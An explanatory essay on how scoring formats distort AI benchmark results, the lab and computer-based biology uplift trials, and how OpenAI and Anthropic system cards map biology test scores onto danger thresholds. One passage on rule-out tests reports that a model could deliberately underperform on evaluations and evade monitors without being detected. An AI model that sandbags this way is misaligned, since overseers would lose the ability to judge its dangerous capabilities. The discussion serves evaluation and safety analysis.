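In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts sorted apparent errors into three groups: real mistakes by the model, faulty questions or reference solutions, and correct answers that the grader rejected. These rejections came mainly from rule-based grading programs that didn't recognize a correct formula written in an equivalent form. The paper describes the leading physics benchmarks as nearly saturated after this regrading.

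### All-or-nothing scoring

Some questions list several statements and ask for all the true ones. Under all-or-nothing scoring, which the Virology Capabilities Test also uses, one wrong judgment loses the whole point. If a model judges five statements independently and is right 90% of the time on each, it gets the whole question right with probability

$$0.9^5 = 0.59.$$

The same model therefore scores 90% per statement and 59% per question. If it got either every statement in a question right or every one wrong, it would score 90% per question too, and if no two errors fell on the same question, it would score 50%. The expected score from guessing also drops, from 50% for one statement to about 3% for five.

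*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui et al., 2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 select-all-that-apply questions. The best model, OpenAI's o3, got only 41.8% of the questions completely right. On average, 87.5% of the options it picked were correct, and it found 81% of the correct options. Non-expert humans got 18% of the questions completely right.

Most models picked too few options. When the researchers told three models how many options were correct, the average share of completely right answers rose from 33% to 54%. These models evidently knew more than their 33% score reflected. But a moderator who labels abusive posts doesn't know in advance how many labels apply, so deciding how many to apply is part of the job.

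### Below chance on matched pairs

*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested fifteen models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on pairs of medical notes that differed by one sentence. Only one note in each pair contained an error, such as a wrong diagnosis. Each model saw the notes separately and classified each one as correct or incorrect. It got credit for a pair only if it classified both notes correctly.

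As in the earlier example with pairs of functions, coin tosses would earn 25% on this strict score. Of the 15 models, 13 averaged below 25% across four test sets in English, Chinese and Japanese. Yet many of them had F1 scores above 0.6, which is usually considered moderate performance.

Most of these "below chance" models did at least as well as guessing at telling the notes apart. We can estimate their pairwise accuracy as before, with a coin toss wherever the two verdicts agree, even though Zhang and Beheshti didn't tell the models that exactly one note was faulty and ask them to pick it. This estimate is the average of the first two columns below.

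| | Faulty notes flagged | Correct notes cleared | Both notes right | Estimated pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69% | 51% | 28% | 60% |
| MedGemma 27B | 61% | 56% | 23% | 59% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 85% | 21% | 10% | 53% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94% | 7% | 5% | 51% |
| Coin toss for each note | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always "error" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

MedGemma 27B is below chance on the strict score but clearly above chance on the pairwise estimate. It judged both notes correctly in 23% of pairs and both incorrectly in about 6%, whereas coin tosses would produce 25% of each. In the other 71% or so, it gave both notes the same verdict, which earns no credit on the strict score but is unsurprising when the notes differ by a single sentence.

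Gemma 3-4B really is close to guessing. It flagged nearly every note and cleared only 7% of the correct ones, so it could hardly have got more than 7% of pairs right. This weakness shows in the strict score but not in F1. In one of the English test sets, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest pair scores.

F1 can also make a better model look worse. Zhang and Beheshti ran OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on the same English set, where it got 42.3% of pairs right, far more than any of the 15 models. Its F1 was 0.66, lower than the score of about 0.69 that a program would have gotten by flagging every note in that set.

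When models flagged both notes in a pair from this set, they quoted the faulty sentence as evidence 69% of the time on average, compared with about 13% for a sentence picked at random. They may have been able to locate the sentence that mattered but not judge whether it was wrong. But the altered sentence often contains the diagnosis, which a model might quote anyway.

The strict score is the right one for a hospital that wants to check notes one at a time, because a tool that flags both versions of a note doesn't help. It is a poor measure of whether a model can detect any difference between the two versions. The results also provide little evidence about the best current models, since the study covered mostly small ones that a hospital could run on its own computers.

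### When the scoring ignores what the model could work out

The strict score has a precedent in Winoground, a test with 400 groups of two images and two captions. The two captions use the same words in a different order, and each fits only one of the images. The model rates how well each caption fits each image. To get credit for a group, it must rate the right caption higher for each image and the right image higher for each caption. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) explains that random ratings get credit one time in six.

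Suppose a model gives these ratings:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Image 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Suppose caption 1 belongs to image 1 and caption 2 to image 2. The model rates the right caption higher for each image, but it fails the group because it rates caption 2 higher with image 1 than with image 2. If it had to match each caption to a different image, it would choose the correct pairing, because those ratings add up to 1.5 and the ratings for the wrong pairing add up to 1.2.

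*Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) scored models by this total instead, which raised GPT-4.1's score from 69.75% to 91.38%. The chance level also rises, from 17% to 50%, because there are only two possible arrangements. Corrected for guessing, GPT-4.1's score still rises substantially, from about 64% to 83%.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the strict score systematically underestimates models, and note that the model's 91.38% under the new rule exceeds the estimated human score of 85.5%. But people earned the 85.5% under the strict rule, and they might also do better under the new one. The new score also uses the fact that each caption has exactly one match. Someone searching a photo collection often can't assume that any photo fits the caption.

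### Being right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied strict scoring to questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 136 families of four closely related questions. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

The main score is the chance that a model gets a whole family right when it answers each of the four questions four times, 16 answers in all. If it got question $j$ right $c_j$ times out of six, its score for the family is

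$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{c_j}{4}\bigg/\binom{6}{4}.$$

A model that gets 23 of 24 answers right scores only 1/3 on that family, because 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to the question with the error exclude the wrong one.

The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries and averaged 86% on the 16-answer score. They also got at least one answer right in every family, so the same answers can produce a score of 100%, 97% or 86%. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the 16-answer score would be about 61%. The errors must therefore be concentrated in a few questions.

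Consistency scoring can separate questions that a model always gets wrong from those it sometimes gets wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and would get a question right four times in a row 97.5% of the time. Nearly all its errors were on questions it missed every time, so asking again wouldn't help. The smaller GPT-6 Luna was right on 74.8% of single tries but would be right four times in a row only 60.9% of the time, so many of its errors were on questions it sometimes got right. Single-try accuracy doesn't show this difference, which matters to a company running the same task thousands of times without checking the results.

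The 86% doesn't mean that models are less reliable than people. Human testers answered one question from each family once and were right 90.8% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would answer 16 in a row correctly only about 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the benchmark probably exaggerates how often models fail on everyday questions. Refusals count as errors, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points.

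### Can producing be easier than choosing?

A model that can write a good answer may not be able to recognize one. An early paper on this, *The Generative AI Paradox* (West and colleagues, 2023), compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, both at writing answers and at picking the right answer from a list. On 10 of the 13, at least one of the models wrote better answers than people did but was worse at picking the right one.

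The claim is that the models were worse at picking answers than you would expect of a person who wrote equally well. This doesn't mean they were better at writing answers than at picking them, and for images their accuracy was higher at picking than at producing.

The comparison also depends on how subtle the distractors are. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article 100% of the time when the wrong summaries were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People did well on both. A written summary only had to be acceptable to a human judge and could avoid the details that made the subtle distractors hard to reject.

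Later work has mostly found that models check answers more easily than they produce them. *UQ* (2025) found that on hard questions, models' ability to check answers grew faster than their ability to produce them, although the best producer wasn't always the best checker. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on sentences containing invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. When training continued on other subjects, they also lost the ability to state the fact sooner than the ability to confirm it.

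The exception came when the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version. The models gave the new cure when asked for the cure, but when asked about each one separately, they said that both the old and the new were right. A model that does this scores 50% on a balanced yes/no test, the same as guessing, even though it answers an open question correctly.

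## Do high biology scores carry over to people doing the work

AI companies test their models on biology questions partly to find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. Because the danger depends on what a person could do with the model's answers, researchers also measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model's help than with other resources such as the internet. Two studies from February 2026, one in a laboratory and one using computer-based tests, measured the uplift that nearly the same models gave to novices and found very different results.

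### The Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies and found that the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and LAB-Bench were among the three most common public ones.

The VCT has 322 questions about practical problems in virology, 221 of them with an image. Each describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. In *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organization, explains how it built the test. Sixty-eight virologists contributed over 500 questions from their laboratory experience, and other experts reviewed and edited them. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

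*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format, in which the test-taker sees 4 to 10 statements and must pick out all the true ones. Marking is all-or-nothing, so guessing by coin toss would earn the point about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

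The low expert average comes partly from the marking. If a question has six statements and the test-taker judges each one independently, getting all six right 22.1% of the time corresponds to judging about 78% of statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% corresponds to 87%. The answers are also unusually hard to look up, because SecureBio removed the questions where this was easy. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, which another virologist may reasonably dispute. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying the expert consensus, while models are surprisingly good at it. The 22.1% therefore doesn't mean that virologists fail to solve four out of five problems in their own laboratories, where they can repeat an experiment or ask a colleague.

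*LAB-Bench*, from the research group FutureHouse, is a set of multiple-choice tests covering scientific literature, figures, tables, databases, laboratory protocols, and DNA and protein sequences. In its troubleshooting test, ProtocolQA, the model must find errors deliberately added to published protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the mistakes people make in practice, and point out that someone with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol. They consider the VCT much more informative about biological risk.

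Human experts scored 79% on ProtocolQA, so an expert-level score there means something very different from one on the VCT. Both formats also give the test-taker information that a person in a laboratory wouldn't have. ProtocolQA's options include the right answer, and the VCT's include all the true statements, although the test doesn't reveal how many are true.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial that the research nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of experience with the main laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. The researchers assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use AI models as well. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude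 Opus 4, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added in the last weeks. None had the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests.

All participants received four hours of training in using language models before the assignment. They then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no protocols, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

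The five tasks represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials and a harmless virus. The main outcome measured was whether participants succeeded at all three "core" tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
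|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five with the internet alone and four with models. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. With one more success in the group with models, the two rates would have been almost equal.

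The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence against a modest benefit but fairly good evidence against a very large one.

The other results lean toward a modest benefit. Participants with AI models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Among those who attended nearly every session, 80% of the group with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the group without. This difference was statistically significant, but the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. The difference among all participants narrowly missed significance. In a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, AI made success at a typical task an estimated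 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had more completions at 21 of them. These steps aren't independent evidence, because anyone who drops out at an early step also counts as missing all the later ones, so a few extra people getting started can put one group ahead at every step.

### What the experts had forecast

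In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the main outcome. They were 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The last column shows each group's median forecast for participants with models divided by its median forecast for those without.

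| | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The trial contradicts the predicted success rates more clearly than the predicted ratios of success with AI to success without it. Four of the 77 people using models succeeded, so the true rate is probably between 2% and 13%, and even the superforecasters' prediction of 16% was too high. But a ratio of 2.3 is inside the trial's confidence interval. The virologists' predictions of how many novices would succeed were the least accurate, but they expected the smallest relative benefit from AI, and their ratio of 1.3 is close to the pooled estimate of 1.42.

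The result changed opinions about risk only a little. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Novices who beat experts on a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI and SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, including the VCT and LAB-Bench. Ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered the question sets over two months. They alternated between using models and using only the internet, and had up to 90 minutes for each VCT question. Another 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks, usually one each, with or without models.

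The study's headline result is that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4-fold.

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with models, while experts scored 31.0%. The exception was a molecular biology test, on which experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%.

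Novices did no better with models on one long virology task, scoring 53% with them and 58% without. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the part of the task where a model would have helped most. This fits Ho and Berg's complaint about ProtocolQA, since a model's ability to supply information helps less when a person already has the right document.

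On several tests, the novices also did worse than the models alone. The best model scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, nearly twice the score of the novices who could consult it. About 83% of the participants with models tried to verify the answers. Checking is usually sensible, but a novice may reject a correct answer. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

### Why the two studies disagree

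The two studies used mostly the same generation of models, so model age can't explain why their results differ. Safeguards probably can't either, because they were off in the laboratory trial, and in the computer study about 90% of the participants with access to models showed no sign of trouble with safeguards.

Chance explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it. If models had raised success 3.4-fold in the laboratory, about 17 of the 77 people with models would have completed the core tasks, but only four did. The computer study collected many answers to its question sets, but from only ten people. Some of them may have been unusually good at using models, since several participants in the study had previously evaluated language models or worked on prompts.

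SecureBio removed questions from the VCT that non-experts could answer with a web search, and the study's comparison group was novices with a web search. Their 5.1% score was therefore low partly by design, which made a large ratio more likely. In the laboratory, 55% of people with only the internet succeeded at cell culture, so even a perfect success rate with models would have been less than twice as high.

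All-or-nothing marking increases the ratio further. With six statements per question, and assuming independent judgments, scores of 5.1% and 27.7% correspond to getting about 61% and 81% of the statements right. A gain of 20 percentage points on each judgment can therefore produce a more than fivefold difference in the score. The gain is still real, because novices with models also did better when Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit.

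The tests also spare novices the work of asking a good question. An expert has already noticed the problem, chosen the relevant details and described them in technical language, and a novice can pass all of this to a model. In the laboratory, participants had to notice for themselves that something was wrong and decide what to tell the model. Forty percent of those with models never uploaded an image. The medical trial in an earlier section showed that patients who consult a model about their symptoms have a similar difficulty. But asking more often doesn't seem to be enough, since participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

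Hands-on skill is the most obvious explanation, and some evidence supports it. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. But the results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. Models seemed to help most with cell culture, which requires careful handling and a trained eye, and showed no benefit in cloning, which involves a lot of planning at a desk.

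In the transcripts, models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task, which may explain the result. People with models made their first request for materials sooner, but they requested the correct ones at about the same rate as everyone else. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Bad advice was therefore an obstacle, as well as missing hands-on knowledge.

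The researchers had chosen these models partly for their high scores on ProtocolQA, the VCT and LAB-Bench's cloning questions. The cloning questions are multiple choice, whereas the laboratory participants needed a model to propose the right materials without a short list of answers to choose from. This is the pattern you would expect if the options had inflated the scores, but it isn't proof, because the test questions and the laboratory task differ in other ways too.

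### Are novices the right people to test?

Critics of the laboratory trial argue that a new model would help trained people cause harm long before it could help novices. Someone with training knows what to ask, recognizes a bad answer and may need help with only one step. Waiting for novices to succeed in a trial could therefore mean noticing the danger too late. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with advanced scientific degrees.

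*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) offers some indirect support for this view. The benchmark, which is unrelated to LAB-Bench, comes from the company Gamow Labs and consists of 20 real decisions about which experiment to run next. An agent receives the laboratory's records up to that point and must choose the next step without a list of options. The two best agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist could supply such a hint, but a novice probably couldn't.

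The score may understate the agents' judgment because the criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, and other choices might also have been reasonable. Reilly and colleagues also reworked tasks that a model passed too easily.

The best reason to study novices is that there are so many of them. In a country with 300 million people and 200,000 biology PhDs, there are about 1,500 other people for every PhD. If people in both groups were equally likely to attempt an attack, PhDs would account for most of the successes only if their attempts were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed. Neither study measured how much more likely a PhD is to succeed, and the answer also depends on who has access to a laboratory. Tests of novices and tests of experts therefore cover different parts of the risk, and a reassuring result for one group is weak evidence about the other.

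Trials with experts are harder to run. In an essay published by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors points out that experts are harder to recruit and that success in original research is harder to define than success at a standard procedure. Experts also differ much more from one another than novices do. One way to account for these differences is to have each expert do some tasks with models and comparable tasks without them, as the ten novices did in the computer study.

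Some evidence about trained scientists comes from outside such trials. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, covered in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. The report concerns ordinary research, so it doesn't show how much a model could help an expert get past one particular obstacle.

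### What has changed since mid-2025

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. This delay matters most for tasks where participants were held back by the models' advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than the mid-2025 ones, including on which DNA fragments and assembly method to choose, where the earlier advice had misled participants. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a benefit in cloning that the original didn't.

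Even with better advice, a user would still have to describe the problem and carry out the work. Newer tests are meant to measure more of what happens before someone has a well-formed question. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that tests built from the charts and images in published papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results, which include failed experiments and conflicting observations. But someone else still supplies the model's data, so even a high score wouldn't show that a novice could produce usable data or act on the answer.

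After seeing the 2025 results, forecasters expected 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. A trial of the same size would be too small to detect changes like these. A trial would need more than 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%.

METR's essay proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on every model. It puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and names skilled staff as the main bottleneck. The essay also warns that a trial measures the model together with its users' skill at using it. If novices learn to ask better questions, a repeat could find more uplift even with the same models.

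## How test formats enter decisions about dangerous capabilities

Laboratory trials are too slow and expensive to run before every release, so AI companies mostly use quicker tests to decide whether a new model is dangerous. Several steps lie between a test score and that decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the company published with the model in September, shows them clearly:

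1. OpenAI starts with a threat model, a description of who might cause what harm. One of its threat models is a novice who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat.
2. It sets capability thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold could give such a novice meaningful help. A model at the "Critical" threshold could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the work itself.
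3. It chooses proxy tests, since nobody can safely test the real thing. OpenAI's hypothesis is that novices mainly lack hands-on laboratory skills, so it runs four tests of practical knowledge and troubleshooting.
4. It picks a cut-off for each test, usually from the scores of human experts.
5. It makes a judgment. Astra was above the cut-off on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution, while noting that laboratory studies may change this conclusion.

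Outsiders have little say in the early steps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI 25% on outside validation of its threat models because the company's own safety advisory group approves them.

### Why an easy test can be useful

A "pass" on one of these tests is bad news, because it means the model scored above the cut-off. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous and gives it a multiple-choice test. Of dangerous models, 95% would pass. So would 60% of harmless ones, because the options help them too. For 1,000 such models, the results would be:

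| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Total | 635 | 365 | 1,000 |

Of the 635 models that pass, 95 are dangerous, so a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to only 15%. A fail lowers it to 1.4%, since only 5 of the 365 models that fail are dangerous. This is a rule-out test, so a fail is reassuring, but a pass doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

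Multiple-choice tests suit the task of ruling out dangerous capabilities because they are easy. A model that can't pick the right answer from a list is unlikely to produce it unaided. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, uses this reasoning in a sample text for companies. There, a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has them, and calls for more tests.

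On a hard test, a pass is stronger evidence than a fail. If 40% of dangerous models and 2% of harmless ones would pass, a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 69%, but a fail lowers it only from 10% to 6.4%.

Passing several easy tests is weaker evidence than it seems. Passing three independent tests like the one in the table would raise the probability from 10% to 31%. But if the same harmless models pass every time, perhaps because they are good at eliminating wrong options, the second and third passes add no evidence, and the probability stays at 15%, where it was after the first pass.

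### When a fail stops being reassuring

A failed test is reassuring only if dangerous models almost always pass, and a restricted format can understate what a model knows. Suppose strict all-or-nothing marking cuts the pass rates to 70% for dangerous models and 40% for harmless ones. The probability that a model that fails is dangerous then rises from 1.4% to 5.3%.

A model can also fail a test because it refuses to answer. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that people outside the field would struggle to find. The cut-off is 80%, or 48 right answers. Astra scored 63.3%, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a right answer. The two scores imply 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 errors. To reach the cut-off, Astra would have needed to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right, compared with about four expected from blind guessing.

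Counting refusals as right answers makes sense in a rule-out test, because a model that still fails lacks the answers. But it makes a pass even weaker evidence of danger. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, excludes refused questions from the score. On OpenAI's 60 questions, that method would give 86%, still above the cut-off, though this figure could be too high if the refused questions were harder than the others.

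Anthropic avoids most refusals by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse harmful requests but still occasionally refuses. A model could also fail on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. This doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted, but a company might not notice if it did.

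Finally, a test becomes useless if every model passes, because a pass is then no evidence of danger and no model produces the fail that would be reassuring. OpenAI thinks two of its four High tests may have reached this point and is considering retiring them.

An easier test format can raise scores and hide differences between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that OpenAI tested o3 on a version of the VCT, SecureBio's virology test, with a single right answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio used the usual all-or-nothing version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

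### Anthropic's September 2026 system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is for the public, while vetted users can get Mythos, which has looser restrictions. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel one.

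Anthropic's CB-1 cut-off on the VCT is 0.221, the average score of expert virologists. OpenAI's cut-off on the same test is 0.31, roughly the 80th percentile of experts. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Leading models now score far above both cut-offs, so the choice between them hardly matters.

Small differences between models on this test don't mean much. In the old version of the test software, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 5 scored 0.59. In Anthropic's updated version, Mythos 5 scored higher, 0.59 to 0.55.

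Mythos 5.1 also passed two longer virology tasks, scoring 0.81 and 0.87 against a cut-off of 0.80. It failed a test of whether it could design DNA that gets past suppliers' safety screening, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic takes little reassurance from this failure and plans to drop the test, because the automatic grading may reject designs that would work and accept others that wouldn't. It concludes that the model may have crossed CB-1 and applies the matching safeguards.

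For CB-2, Anthropic used two tests from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, both based on unpublished data. The first concerns the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which don't cause disease and which gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells. The model estimates the probability that each of 1,000 altered shell sequences will assemble properly, and Anthropic scores the estimates by AUC. The result counts as notable if the model, using only its own reasoning, has a higher average AUC than a simple application of ESM-2, a freely available protein model.

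Mythos 5.1 passed the test, but no human has a score on it. The result therefore can't show whether the model matches a specialist, which is the question behind CB-2.

The AUC also doesn't show how many of the top-ranked candidates would work. Anthropic suggests that such predictions could filter candidates before laboratory experiments, and a laboratory would probably make only the most promising few. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 sequences would assemble, a laboratory can test 20, and the model's AUC is 0.80. If the scores of working and failing sequences follow normal distributions of equal width, about 12 of the top 20 will work. If the working sequences' scores spread twice as widely as the others', nearly all 20 will work. If they spread half as widely, only one or two will, which is no better than choosing at random.

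Anthropic has partly addressed this problem in the second test. The model receives RNA sequences with measurements of an unknown property, predicts the measurements for other sequences, and designs new sequences that should score highly. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the US job market for machine learning in biology.

Anthropic previously reported the rank correlation between predicted and actual measurements across all sequences, along with the score of the best design. It now also reports the correlation among the top 5% of sequences and the median score of all the designs, because these distinguish recent models better.

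A high overall correlation can hide a complete failure to rank the best sequences. If a model ranks 1,000 sequences perfectly except that the best 50 are in random order, its rank correlation is still about 0.9999, but its correlation among the top 5% is about zero.

Anthropic still applies its cut-offs to the old scores because the human participants competed on those scores. Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile of humans on design and the 90th on prediction, and one of its eight prediction attempts beat the best human.

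Despite these results, Anthropic judged the model to be below CB-2. It called both tests "necessary but insufficient" indicators and based its decision largely on open-ended work with experts. Biology experts who planned catastrophic scenarios with the model gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. None rated it equal to a world-leading specialist.

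Reviewers found that the model rarely had new ideas and kept returning to the same design. It accepted weak plans, sometimes misreported what papers had found, and made errors as large as a factor of ten. Users who knew the subject caught such errors more often, while others carried them forward. Neither Dyno test would reveal most of these weaknesses, because both supply the problem and the data and ask for answers that a program can score.

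The open-ended evidence wasn't all reassuring. In one exercise, five teams used the model to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams did slightly better overall, but the best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organizers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. Five teams are too few to establish this, but using a model in place of expertise is the kind of substitution CB-2 describes.

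The expert reviews also used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model, which Anthropic suspects had more pronounced weaknesses than the final one. Anthropic says this modestly lowers its confidence. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, had already described the CB-2 judgment as much less clear than for earlier models. In both cases, Anthropic also restricted access to some biology research, although it hadn't declared that the models had reached CB-2.

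### How OpenAI removed the options

OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, the protocol troubleshooting part of LAB-Bench, as short-answer questions to make them harder and more realistic. It gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and set the cut-off at the 80th percentile of their scores, which was 54%. Experts averaged 79% on the original multiple-choice test. The two tests used different experts and different selections of questions, but the gap suggests that people, too, score much lower without answer options. A company that changes the format therefore needs new human scores.

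The four High tests now include two with options and two without:

| Test | Format | Cut-off | Astra's score | Counting refusals as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Pick all true statements | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Practical knowledge | Pick one of four | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| ProtocolQA | Short answer | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answer | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

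ProtocolQA is the only test that Astra failed after the adjustment for refusals. Astra passed TroubleshootingBench, which also has no answer options, so the lack of options alone doesn't explain the failure. TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished protocols from scientists' own laboratories, with subtler errors. Astra's ordinary scores on the two tests are 7 points apart, but the cut-off for TroubleshootingBench is almost 18 points lower because the experts found that test harder.

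The harder ProtocolQA can still measure progress after models have mastered the original, but failing it is less reassuring than failing the easier version. A model that can fix 41% of protocols without seeing answer options might still be useful to a novice. OpenAI did not treat this one failure as a reason to place Astra below High.

For the Critical threshold, OpenAI uses a version of the shell-assembly test that gives the model 5,000 labeled examples and scores it by rank correlation. ESM-2 scores 0.288, Astra scored 0.528, and the cut-off is 0.600. Astra therefore failed despite clearly beating ESM-2, whereas Mythos 5.1 passed its version by beating ESM-2. The two versions differ too much to compare the models, but a reader who sees only "above the cut-off" or "below the cut-off" could easily reach the wrong conclusion about which company's model is better at the task.

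OpenAI set the 0.600 cut-off with guidance from experts inside and outside the company. It chose the cut-offs for its three new Critical tests using internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that the choice was difficult. Astra scored below all of the cut-offs for those tests.

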